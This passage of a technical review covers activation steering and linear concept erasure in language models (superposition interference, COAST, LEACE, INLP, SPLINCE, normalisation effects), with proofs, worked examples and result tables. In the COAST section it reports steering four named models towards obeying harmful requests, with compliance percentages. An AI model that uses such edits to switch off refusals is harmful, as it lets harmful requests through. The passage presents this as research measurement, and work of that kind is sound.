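Interference from many features can accumulate or cancel. Suppose k features are active with strengths of at most 1, and no overlap exceeds μ. The interference in another reading is then at most kμ, which occurs when all contributions are as large as possible and have the same sign. If the contributions are independent with mean zero, their variances add, and the typical interference is only √k times the root-mean-square overlap. The same formulas give the side effect of an edit that changes k features at once.

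In the running example, with random directions and k = 20, the worst-case bound on interference is 20 × 0.106 = 2.1, twice the strength of a fully active feature. The typical interference is √20 × 0.0156 = 0.07, so the bound is about 30 times larger than what usually happens.

To keep the worst case, kμ, below 0.1 with 20 active features, μ must be below 0.005. By the Welch bound, that requires a width of at least 28,600 dimensions, seven times as many as the model has. Better linear probes would not help much. Garg and colleagues prove that for any choice of stored directions and linear probes, the width must grow almost as fast as k² if every combination of k active features is to be readable. With nonlinear decoding, the width needs to grow only in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor, but decoding each activation requires solving an optimisation problem.

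Miller and colleagues derive a version of their bound for K active features chosen uniformly at random, with independent strengths of mean zero and variance σ². For an edit of size δ, this bound is proportional to Kσ² + δ². With K = 20 and an edit the size of one typical feature (δ = σ), the Kσ² term, which doesn't depend on the edit, makes up over 95% of the bound.

The √k estimate assumes that errors are independent, which is questionable because training may arrange directions according to which features occur together, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds in small models trained on internet text. Features that are often active together can then overlap in a way that helps the model reconstruct them. For a group of related features, the errors can have the same sign and add up. For example, twenty active features that each overlap with f by 0.2 shift its reading by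 4. The √k estimate is more believable for unrelated features.

### Sparse activity and thresholds

Models can tolerate overlap partly because most features are inactive on most inputs. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two on-or-off features stored in one dimension. One adds 1 to the activation h and the other subtracts 1. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, can read the first feature from h and the second from −h. Both readings are correct unless the features are active together and cancel. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, this happens on one in 10,000 inputs. Linear readings do much worse, explaining at most half of the variance of either feature.

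An edit that adds 1 on every input to switch on the first feature erases the second whenever it is active, which is on 1% of inputs. This makes collisions a hundred times more common than in the unedited model. Sparsity keeps interference low for the combinations of features that text normally produces, but steering creates other combinations.

Thresholds also protect inactive features better than active ones. When only f₁ of the three features in the plane is active, at strength 1, adding f₂ to the activation lowers the reading of f₃ from −0.5 to −1, but a ReLU outputs zero in both cases. The same edit lowers the reading of f₁ from 1 to 0.5, and the ReLU passes on the full change.

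If features are strictly on or off, a threshold can protect active features too. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses a setting of this kind, with a limit on how many features are on at once, a bound μ on the interference between directions, and a tolerated error when reading each feature. If k features are on, every reading is within kμ of its correct value of 0 or 1. As long as kμ is below ½, a threshold at ½ restores the exact values. An edit of length α along another feature's direction adds an error of at most αμ, so every non-target feature keeps its exact value after the threshold if

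(k + α)μ < ½

This would guarantee zero damage to the restored features despite superposition. With the smallest overlap the Welch bound allows, k + α can be as large as 32, so an activation with 20 active features could take an edit of length 12. With random directions and a largest overlap of 0.106, the limit on k + α drops to 4.7, so the guarantee fails for 20 active features even without an edit.

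The typical case is far better. An activation with 20 active features of strength 1 in random directions has a length of about 4.5, and the reading of an inactive feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of ‖h'‖/64. If the edit is as long as the activation and unrelated to it, probably none of the 100,000 features crosses the threshold by mistake. About four do if the edit is 1.5 times as long as the activation, and about 70 if it is twice as long. Thresholding therefore works well up to a certain edit strength, beyond which errors increase quickly. The instruction-following edits mentioned earlier were 0.5 to 1.5 times as long as the activation, close to where errors start to appear in this toy calculation.

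Garg and colleagues' lower bound still applies when features are on or off and each probe has a bias and an activation function, so thresholds don't remove the worst case. Computing with features takes more neurons than storing them, and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives lower bounds on the number needed. As Shi and colleagues summarise the result, a network of fixed depth and width n can compute only about n²/log n outputs for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, although a layer could store exponentially many features. A model may therefore compute with far fewer features than it could store, which would also make the relevant overlaps smaller.

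### Overlaps in real models

Liu and colleagues measured overlaps between the rows of the final matrix, which produces the logits and has one row per token in the vocabulary. They tested four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap was roughly 1 divided by the width, as it would be for random directions. The largest overlaps are hard to infer from this average, and tokens are only a stand-in for the features in a middle layer.

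Related concepts overlap much more. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions for scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, using ten pairs of opposites for each. If the directions were orthogonal, any three principal components would explain 9% of their variance. The first three explained over 45% in Llama 3.2 3B and over 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. If the analysis weights each direction equally, the root-mean-square overlap must be at least about 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger. These values are twelve or thirteen times those for random directions.

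These overlaps affected the output. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word's activations along one scale, by a third of their length, and then asked the model to rate the word on another scale. The second rating shifted roughly in proportion to the overlap between the two scales. This shift was smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect on the steered scale, so the larger model may respond less to steering in general.

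The overlaps also matched the associations of 1,750 human survey respondents. If people who find something beautiful also tend to find it soft, it may be correct for a model steered towards "beautiful" to output "soft" more often. Whether that counts as collateral damage depends on the purpose of the edit. The 32 scales were chosen for a study of meaning, so they aren't a random sample of a model's features. The earlier comparison of behaviours by Sharma and colleagues also found no such simple relation with overlap.

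Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features inside Gemma 2 2B and found that the features overlapped most when training didn't penalize overlap. Stronger penalties reduced the overlap without a significant change in accuracy on school-level mathematics. Some of the interference was therefore avoidable, at least in a model that they had also fine-tuned to work with the autoencoder.

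### Choosing the edit when features are uneven

When features cluster, two edits of the same length can cause very different amounts of damage, so the choice of direction matters. Nguyen and colleagues propose a method called COAST for finding the least harmful edit. They rescale the activation h to length 1 and look for a new activation x, also of length 1, whose reading along the target direction t equals a chosen value s. Among all such x, they minimise the cost

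(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ over the non-target features, which makes the cost equal to the mean squared change in their readings.

The simplest edit that meets the two constraints is spherical interpolation, or Slerp. It rotates h directly towards or away from t until the reading is s, and it gives the permitted x that is closest to h. Nguyen and colleagues identify three cases in which Slerp also minimises the damage:

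- The damage is the worst case over all directions perpendicular to t.
- The damage is the worst case over all directions whose overlap with t is at most some small ε.
- The features are spread uniformly over the sphere, which makes Σ a multiple of the identity.

The constraints fix the change along t. In all three cases, the rest of the damage depends only on how far x moves in the other directions, so the allowed point closest to x does the least damage. A tight frame behaves like the uniform case. In the two worst-case versions, any allowed direction could be a feature, so there is no reason to avoid one more than another. COAST can therefore improve on Slerp only if the features are uneven and Σ describes the unevenness correctly.

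Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. This average equals the covariance of the activations plus a term for their mean. If activations are sums of features, the average weights each feature by its average squared strength and includes the features' tendency to occur together. It takes little compute and needs no autoencoder.

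However, the substitution makes the penalty depend on how often and how strongly each feature is active. A feature active at strength 1 on half of all tokens contributes 0.5 to its own direction, while one active at the same strength on one token in 10,000 contributes 0.0001. If neither overlaps with any other feature, the edit can move the rare feature's reading about 70 times as far for the same penalty. Refusal is rare in ordinary web text, so this penalty might protect it very little. A matrix derived from the model's outputs would measure importance more directly.

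To support their cost, Nguyen and colleagues applied COAST and plain addition to Qwen2.5-14B at various strengths and compared the average cost with accuracy on six small benchmarks. The correlation was below −0.9 on every benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because stronger edits both raise the cost and lower the accuracy, so the length of the edit might correlate with accuracy just as well. Testing Σ itself would require comparing edits of equal length but different cost.

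The comparison with Slerp comes closer to such a test, and the differences are very small. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models towards obeying harmful requests and averaged the results over all steering strengths:

| Model | Benchmark accuracy (%), Slerp → COAST | Harmful requests obeyed (%), Slerp → COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95 → 65.70 | 51.67 → 52.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10 → 60.43 | 52.68 → 54.76 |
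| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41 → 71.39 | 7.64 → 6.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88 → 72.17 | 19.28 → 19.48 |

COAST and Slerp never differ in accuracy by more than 0.33 points. COAST did far better than both plain addition and rotation in a fixed plane, but Slerp must share most of that advantage.

The experiments don't show that the geometry is even, because they barely moved away from Slerp. They took a single gradient step of size 0.3 from the Slerp point, after scaling Σ to make its largest eigenvalue 1. In a direction where the eigenvalue is 0.01, such a step corrects only about 0.6% of the displacement. The method also multiplies s by the magnitude of the original reading, so the new reading never exceeds the old one in magnitude. Most of the edits were therefore probably small and did little damage that a better direction could have prevented.

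### A gap in the convergence theorem

Nguyen and colleagues also state a theorem about the exact version of their method, which follows the steepest descent continuously instead of taking one step. Contrary to the theorem as stated, a descent that starts at the Slerp point does not always reach the global minimum of the cost.

Let h = 0.8t + 0.6e₁ and s = 0, where e₁ and e₂ are unit vectors perpendicular to t and to each other. Let Σ be diagonal, with a weight of 10 on e₁ and 0.1 on e₂. The permitted points are x = x₁e₁ + x₂e₂ with x₁² + x₂² = 1. Apart from a constant, the cost is

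10(x₁ − 0.6)² + 0.1x₂²

The Slerp point is e₁, with a cost of 1.6. Replacing x₂² with 1 − x₁² turns the cost into 9.9x₁² − 12x₁ + 3.7, which is lowest at x₁ = 0.606. The minimum cost is therefore 0.064, at 0.606e₁ ± 0.795e₂. The descent never reaches either point from e₁, because moving along the permitted circle towards e₂ or −e₂ changes the cost equally, so the slope at e₁ is exactly zero.

For the case where h has no component along the flattest direction, here e₂, the proof cites a lemma that every local minimum is global and concludes that the descent must succeed. But a descent can also stop at a stationary point that isn't a minimum, such as e₁, which is a local maximum on the circle. In practice, rounding errors would probably push the descent off e₁.

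In a second example, the descent fails even with rounding errors. This example uses the same h and s, but Σ has a weight of 0.1 on e₁, 10 on e₂ and 1 on t, with an entry of −0.2 linking e₁ and t. The descent starts at e₁ and stays there because e₁ is now a true local minimum. The objective is 0.784 at e₁ and 0.384 at the global minimum, −e₁.

The missing condition concerns v, the unit vector perpendicular to t that minimizes vᵀΣv. It is sufficient that h and Σ(h − st) have nonzero components of the same sign along v. The descent then stays in the half of the permitted sphere where it starts, and the only stationary point in that half is the global minimum. Neither example meets this condition, because both components are zero in the first and they are 0.6 and −0.1 in the second.

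Nguyen and colleagues also describe a slower solver that finds all the roots of an equation in one variable, λ, and keeps the solution with the lowest objective value. It solves the second example correctly. In the first, it finds only e₁ and −e₁ and misses the true minimum, which has λ = −0.1. The solver inverts Σ + λI, and that matrix has no inverse at λ = −0.1. To guarantee the global minimum, the solver would have to check such values of λ separately.

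## Erasing a concept with the least change

The edits so far start from a direction, but concept erasure starts from labelled examples, such as activations marked with the gender of the person a text describes. It aims to make the label unpredictable while changing the activations as little as possible. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) solved this problem exactly for linear predictors in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure).

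### Linear guardedness

Let z be the label of an activation h. A linear predictor computes scores b + Wh, and a loss function measures how badly the scores fit z. The activations linearly guard z if, for every loss that is convex in the scores, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. These losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

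Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently, when the label has zero covariance with each coordinate of h. Linear guardedness can therefore be verified without checking every predictor and every convex loss.

Suppose first that the class means are equal. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. That average score is b plus W times the class mean, so it is the same for every class. Always predicting that score would do at least as well as the linear predictor, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant.

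For the converse, suppose a constant guess is optimal for cross-entropy, with z coded as 0 or 1. The guess must be the frequency p of the class z = 1. At that point, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is the average of (p − z)h, which is minus the covariance of h and z. Since the constant guess is optimal, the derivative is zero, and so is the covariance.

An edit of the form h' = Ph + b therefore guards z exactly when P sends the covariance between h and z to zero. Ablating the difference between two class means meets this condition, as does spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that extends the ablation to more than two classes. Infinitely many other edits also meet it, and they do different amounts of damage.

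### The LEACE formula

Let μ be the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and Σ_hz the matrix of covariances between activations and labels. LEACE works in three steps:

1. Subtract μ from h and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2). This is called whitening, and it gives every direction a variance of 1.
2. Project the result onto the columns of WΣ_hz, the only whitened directions that covary with the label.
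3. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from h.

If P is the projection in step 2 and W⁺ undoes the whitening, then h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

For a concrete case, take activations with two uncorrelated coordinates, means of zero and variances of 4 and 1. Half of the activations have z = 1, and each coordinate has a covariance of 0.4 with z, so the class means are (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8). Whitening halves the first coordinate and turns the covariance vector (0.4, 0.4) into (0.2, 0.4). Projecting onto this direction and undoing the whitening shows that LEACE removes

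((h₁ + 4h₂)/5) × (1, 1)

The average square of the multiplier is (4 + 16)/25 = 0.8, and the squared length of (1, 1) is 2, so the average squared change is 1.6. Ordinary ablation instead removes ((h₁ + h₂)/2) × (1, 1), so its average squared change is 2 × 5/4 = 2.5.

LEACE is oblique because it removes along the difference between the class means, as ablation does, but uses the best linear predictor of z to determine how much to remove. That predictor gives more weight to the second coordinate, which has the same covariance with z as the first but less variation unrelated to z. If the activations are centred and white, LEACE and ablation coincide, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves for steering that removes a concept.

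Ablation is an orthogonal projection, so it moves each activation to the nearest point on its target line, h₁ + h₂ = 0. LEACE does better on average because its target line, h₁ + 4h₂ = 0, is closer to the activations on average. Some activations still move farther under LEACE. For example, it moves (0, 2) by 2.3, while ablation moves it by 1.4.

### What the minimum means for other readings

LEACE minimises the average squared change under every inner product, so the same edit is optimal even if some directions count more than others. Whitening expresses each coordinate of the activation as a weighted sum of uncorrelated variables with variance 1. Guardedness requires the edit to zero the weights on the variables that covary with z, but doesn't constrain the other weights. The average squared change in a coordinate is the sum of the squared changes in its weights, so it is smallest when the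 edit leaves the unconstrained weights unchanged. This holds for each coordinate separately, so the same edit is best however the coordinates are weighted.

The theorem also allows an inner product that counts only the component along one direction f. So among all affine edits that guard z on the same data, LEACE makes the smallest possible mean squared change to the reading along each direction.

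The formula also gives the size of that minimum. LEACE removes a share of the reading's variance equal to the squared correlation between the reading and the best linear prediction of z. In the example, this share is 20% for the first coordinate and 80% for the second. If a reading has no covariance with z, LEACE doesn't change it on any input.

The smallest edit that erases z can still change another concept a lot. If that concept's reading has a correlation of 0.95 with the prediction of z, LEACE removes about 90% of that reading's variance. LEACE also doesn't account for how much later layers depend on what it removes.

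### Iterative projection and tests on BERT

Before LEACE, a common method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the concept, ablates the classifier's weight vector and repeats. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves that for linear regression this can remove more dimensions than necessary. In the example above, the best regression weights point along (1, 4). Ablating that direction leaves a covariance with z of about (0.28, −0.07), so a new linear predictor can still explain 9% of the variance of z, down from 80%. A second round deletes the only remaining dimension, although ablating (1, 1) alone would have been enough.

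Ravfogel and colleagues propose RLACE, which treats erasure as a game. One player chooses a linear predictor to minimise the loss, and the other chooses a projection of fixed rank to maximise it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested RLACE in five language models with probes that predict whether an answer is correct. It reports each probe's AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. RLACE reduced the AUC to chance (0.48 to 0.51), while 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75.

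Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, an older language model that predicts masked words. They removed gender from its final-layer vectors for short biographies. Only LEACE brought gender prediction down to chance with a small edit, although RLACE came close. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between genders in how often it correctly recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

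They also removed information about 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time. LEACE reduced the rank of the activations by 17, while twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, almost half of BERT's 768 dimensions, without fully removing the information. INLP harmed word prediction most at layer 6, whereas LEACE did little harm before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. If LEACE's result is closer to the truth, an experimenter relying on INLP would have placed the model's use of parts of speech several layers too early.

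Removing the direction with the most variance is a poor substitute for LEACE. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) finds that removing principal components improved document embeddings less consistently than LEACE did and strongly degraded their scores on a general benchmark.

### Erasing at every layer

A concept guarded at one layer can become linearly predictable again at a later one. For example, a coordinate might be −1 or 1 in class A and −3 or 3 in class B, with both values equally likely in each class. Both class means are 0, so the coordinate guards the class. But after a ReLU, its mean is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, a difference that a linear predictor can use.

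Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the concept at the input of every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Each edit changes the activations that reach later layers, so the erasers must be fitted in order, each on activations that all the earlier ones have already changed. For example, suppose the class means at layer 2 originally differ along (1, 1) but differ by (1, 0) after the edit at layer 1. An orthogonal eraser fitted to the original model would remove only (0.5, 0.5) of this new difference and leave (0.5, −0.5).

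The table shows the results of scrubbing part-of-speech information, in bits per byte of text (lower is better). The control removes a random subspace of the same rank. The last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
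| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information and that SAL does more collateral damage than LEACE. The comparison with SAL is convincing, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the oblique projection, because SAL also lacks a bias term and so removes part of the mean activation.

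The evidence for reliance on part of speech is weaker. The control matches the rank of the edit but not its size. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random 17-dimensional subspace holds on average 0.4% of an activation's squared length, and the part-of-speech directions probably hold much more. Three of the Pythia models also did worse after LEACE than the frequency baseline. Missing part-of-speech information can't fully explain this, because the baseline doesn't use it either. Some of the loss probably occurred because later layers received activations unlike any in their training. If so, even the smallest possible edit at each layer did considerable collateral damage to the output.

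### Correlated concepts

LEACE removes part of any concept correlated with the target. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLINCE, which protects one chosen task y. SPLINCE still minimises the average squared change, but requires the covariance between the activations and y to stay exactly the same.

To continue the example, let the covariance of h with y be (0.8, 0.2). LEACE changes it to (0.48, −0.12), while SPLINCE preserves it by removing

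((4h₂ − h₁)/3) × (1, 1)

Protecting the task raises the average squared change from 1.6 to 4.4. For a single concept and a single task, the change grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the best linear predictions of z and y. The factor is 2.8 here, where ρ is 0.8, and would be 5.3 at 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. Protection therefore requires the largest increase when the task is most at risk, and it is impossible when ρ is 1.

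Holstege and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier retrained on the edited activations without regularisation makes the same predictions whichever of these methods is used. In the example, LEACE, SPLINCE and ablation all leave a multiple of h₁ − h₂ and differ only in the direction along which they store it, which a retrained classifier can compensate for. The direction does matter if the retraining penalises large weights, and in activation editing, where later layers are fixed.

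Holstege and colleagues tested the fixed case at the last layer of three Llama models. They tried to stop the models from using stereotypes to choose between "he" and "she" after a profession, while preserving the models' use of factual cues such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". All three methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" increased for each unit of the factual score.

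| Model | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE left the models relying on facts more than the other methods did, but in both Llama 2 models that reliance rose above its original level, and LEACE stayed closer to the unedited model. So preserving a covariance exactly didn't preserve the behaviour, even at the last layer. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps, and that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

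*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies another conflict between erasing a concept and keeping a correlated task. In a dataset where 80% of the women and 30% of the men are nurses, if the average activation depended only on profession, the averages for women and men would differ by half the difference between nurses and everyone else. Guarding gender overall requires the averages for women and men to be equal, which would then remove the linear signal for profession. So an edit that guards gender overall and keeps a linear signal for profession must leave gender linearly predictable among nurses, non-nurses or both. This helps explain why gender gaps within professions persisted after LEACE in the BERT experiment.

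He and colleagues found such leakage after LEACE in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. Their alternative guards the concept within each task group but still allows some of it to be inferred from the task itself.

### Recovery by nonlinear predictors

Linear guardedness does not protect against nonlinear predictors. In the example with values of ±1 and ±3, squaring the coordinate identifies the class perfectly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that in practice, nonlinear probes readily recover linearly erased attributes.

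Stacking one linear classifier on another can also recover the concept, because the softmax between them is nonlinear. Suppose a three-way classifier scores its classes x, 0 and −x, where x is the coordinate in the example. The middle class gets a probability of 0.245 when x is ±1 and 0.047 when x is ±3. A second classifier that takes this probability as input separates A from B without error.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arise, it is intractable to block all nonlinear predictors without destroying other information. Some methods are still designed to block nonlinear predictors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), for example, uses projections that make the class distributions match, and finds that the concept becomes harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions.

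### Limits of perfect erasure

Perfect erasure means that the edited representation X' carries no information about the concept A, so no predictor can recover A from X' better than chance. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) gives an upper bound on how much information X' can keep about the original representation X. The bound is H(X|A), the average uncertainty about X once A is known.

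The proof is short. Since X' depends on A only through X, the information X' has about X equals the information it has about X and A together. The latter is the sum of its information about A, which is zero, and its information about X given A, which is at most H(X|A).

If X takes four values with equal probability, it carries 2 bits. If the values are split evenly between two groups, the group accounts for 1 bit, and an eraser can keep the other by merging the values in pairs, one from each group. Keeping u bits requires leaking at least u − H(X|A) bits about the group A, where H(X|A) is the information in X that the group doesn't account for. That is 1 bit here, so keeping 1.5 bits means leaking at least 0.5.

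This limit hardly constrains edits to real activations. A million equally likely activations carry about 20 bits, and erasing a binary concept need not remove more than one of those bits. But by the same argument, X' can carry at most H(B|A) bits about a correlated concept B, which is much stricter. If A and B are both balanced and agree 90% of the time, the limit is 0.47 bits out of 1, so any perfect eraser of A must destroy more than half of the information about B.

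Reaching the overall limit also depends on the data. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a finite set of representations, each belonging to only one concept group. Their method reaches the limit only if every group has the same probabilities, in any order. On synthetic data that met these conditions, it erased the concept and kept the maximum amount of other information. INLP and LEACE kept much of that information but did not fully erase the concept. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, erased the concept but lost much of the other information.

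*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the idea to continuous activations. The ideal eraser maps every class to the same distribution, using a different invertible map for each class, so no information is lost within a class. In practice, MUtE repeatedly rotates the activations and reshapes each coordinate towards a normal distribution, separately for each class. It has to predict each new activation's class to choose the map, and some predictions are wrong, so the guarantee is no longer exact. It also handles only one discrete concept at a time.

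After MUtE, nonlinear probes on four text datasets did no better than guessing the most common class. On the biographies, the accuracy of a retrained profession classifier fell from 80.0% to 70.2% with MUtE, 55.4% with FaRM and 51.2% with KRaM. On a set of tweets where race was the erased concept, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.0% with MUtE, slightly lower than with FaRM or KRaM.

However, a fixed model may not be able to use the information that survives. After MUtE, word vectors matched human judgements of similarity as well as before, but only 19% of each word's nearest neighbours stayed the same. Saillenfest trained new classifiers on the edited vectors. The later layers of a language model aren't retrained after the edit, so they might do much worse.

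### Small samples and shifted data

LEACE guarantees guardedness only on the data used to fit it. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe trained to the optimum on that data must score exactly at chance, so its score is no evidence about guardedness on new data.

The gap can be large when there are many dimensions. For two equally common classes in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and means 4 apart, a linear classifier can reach 98% accuracy. With 10,000 independent activations, the error in the estimated difference between the means is about √(4 × 4,096/10,000) = 1.28 long. The estimated direction is then about 18 degrees off, and removing it leaves the true means about 1.2 apart. With enough new data, a linear classifier could still reach 73% accuracy. Belrose and colleagues fitted their language-model erasers on about 4.2 million tokens. If the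 activations for those tokens were independent, the same calculation would give 51%.

Small samples can also cause unnecessary damage. The LEACE edit depends on the direction of the activations' covariance with the label but not on its size, so a covariance of 0.001 leads to the same edit as one of 0.4. Even labels chosen by coin flips will have some covariance with the activations in a finite sample, and exact LEACE will remove a direction for them. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the concept has as many dimensions as the activation and their covariance matrix is invertible. Exact LEACE must then delete the entire representation, however small the covariances are.

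Fitting an eraser on more data doesn't help if the distribution of activations later changes. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), the network that produces the activations continues to train after LEACE has been fitted. This training can move the concept into directions that the old eraser doesn't remove, so the method refits the eraser every five epochs. Fine-tuning a language model could make an eraser outdated in the same way.

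### Protecting a list of concepts in image generators

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the damage from editing the weights of image generators, but the algebra is close to that of activation editing. An existing method, UCE, changes a weight matrix so that the embedding t of an unwanted concept produces a harmless output. It uses least squares to balance this goal against keeping the outputs for a list of other embeddings unchanged.

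Let N be the sum of the matrices xxᵀ over the target and all the listed embeddings. For one target, the change in the output for a listed embedding p, relative to the change for t, is

tᵀN⁻¹p / tᵀN⁻¹t

By the theorem, if this ratio is at least λ, the damage to p is at least λ times the change to the target. For example, with t = (1, 0) and listed embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), N is diagonal with entries 1.72 and 1.28, and the ratio is 0.6 for both listed concepts. The edit makes only 58% of the intended change to the target, but each listed concept still changes by 60% as much as the target.

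This limit applies to least-squares edits, not all edits, and it depends on how crowded the embeddings are. If the target lay outside the span of the listed embeddings, least squares could change it fully without changing the others.

Zhang and colleagues instead require the change in the weights to be exactly zero on the listed embeddings, much as AlphaSteer does for harmless activations. In the example, this would prevent any edit, because the two listed embeddings span the plane. For long lists, they also use a cut-off on small singular values, so preservation is again only approximate.

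Zhang and colleagues tested the method by erasing ten kinds of object, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier's accuracy on images of the other nine fell by 2.4 points on average, compared with 6.7 for UCE. They explain that accuracy fell despite a theorem of exact preservation because the edited matrices receive each listed embedding only after a vector for its position in the prompt has been added and self-attention has mixed in information from other tokens. When they edited the embedding layer of another generator, FLUX, where no position vectors interfere, the drop was only 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for UCE.

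## Normalisation, attention and gating after the edit

An edit orthogonal to f leaves the reading of f unchanged at the edited layer, but attention and the MLP then add to that reading. Both read a normalised copy of the activation and process it nonlinearly, so an edit along u can change what they add along f.

### Normalisation

Most current language models use RMS normalisation, which divides the activation by its root-mean-square entry, ‖h‖/√d, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Without the gain, the normalised reading of f is

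√d ⟨f, h⟩ / ‖h‖

Suppose that ablating u removes a fraction ρ of the activation's squared length. The new length is ‖h‖√(1 − ρ). If f is orthogonal to u, ⟨f, h⟩ stays the same, so the normalised reading grows by a factor of

1/√(1 − ρ)

This is an increase of 5% for ρ = 0.1 and 41% for ρ = 0.5. The readings of all features orthogonal to u grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them do not change. For h = (3, 4, 12), ablating the first axis removes 5% of the squared length and raises the other two normalised readings by 2.8%. Ablating the third axis removes 85% and multiplies the other two by 2.6. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that the older LayerNorm has the same structure, except that it first subtracts the average entry.

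Adding a vector usually has the opposite effect. If the added vector is perpendicular to h and r times as long, it divides all other normalised readings by √(1 + r²). The ratios of 0.5 to 1.5 that Cai and colleagues selected would reduce those readings by 11% to 45%.

Ablating a single direction usually has a much smaller effect. In the earlier example of an activation of length 100 with a reading of 8, ρ is 0.0064 and the other readings grow by 0.3%. The effect can be larger when a few coordinates dominate the activation. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) describes how one unusually large coordinate inflates the denominator and shrinks all the other coordinates. If such a coordinate accounted for 90% of the squared length, deleting it would multiply the other readings by 3.2.

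The gain can also make orthogonal directions no longer orthogonal, because it stretches some coordinates more than others. With gains of 2 and 1, adding (1, 1)/√2 to an activation adds (2, 1)/√2 after the gain (ignoring the division by length). This changes the reading along (1, −1)/√2 by 0.5, although the two directions are orthogonal in the residual stream. To protect what the next component reads along f, an edit must be perpendicular to the entrywise product of f and the gains.

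Normalisation can weaken the intended effect too. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a steering vector trained for layer 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than one for layer 25. Inserting the vector just after layer 25's input normalisation removed the difference.

### Norm-preserving edits

Rescaling an edited activation to its original length doesn't prevent this interference, because RMS normalisation divides out the length and the next component receives the same vector either way. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compared plain addition with addition followed by rescaling and found that the two behaved very similarly at every strength.

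Rotation in a fixed plane solves the problem at the next normalisation. It preserves the activation's length and every reading perpendicular to the plane, so the normalised values of those readings are unchanged by the edit, apart from the effect of the gain.

Other rotations lack this property. Spherical steering rotates each activation h directly towards a direction s until their cosine reaches a target γ. The plane of rotation contains h, so it isn't perpendicular to the other features active in h. If h starts perpendicular to s, every reading along a direction perpendicular to s is multiplied by √(1 − γ²), a loss of 29% at γ = 0.7. Vu and Nguyen show that ablation followed by normalisation is also a rotation in a plane containing h, which also explains why it rescales the other features.

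Preserving length can even worsen a model's text prediction. Aparin and Gaintseva steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. At γ = 0.7, making the steered activations 20% longer than the originals cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the steered behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 points.

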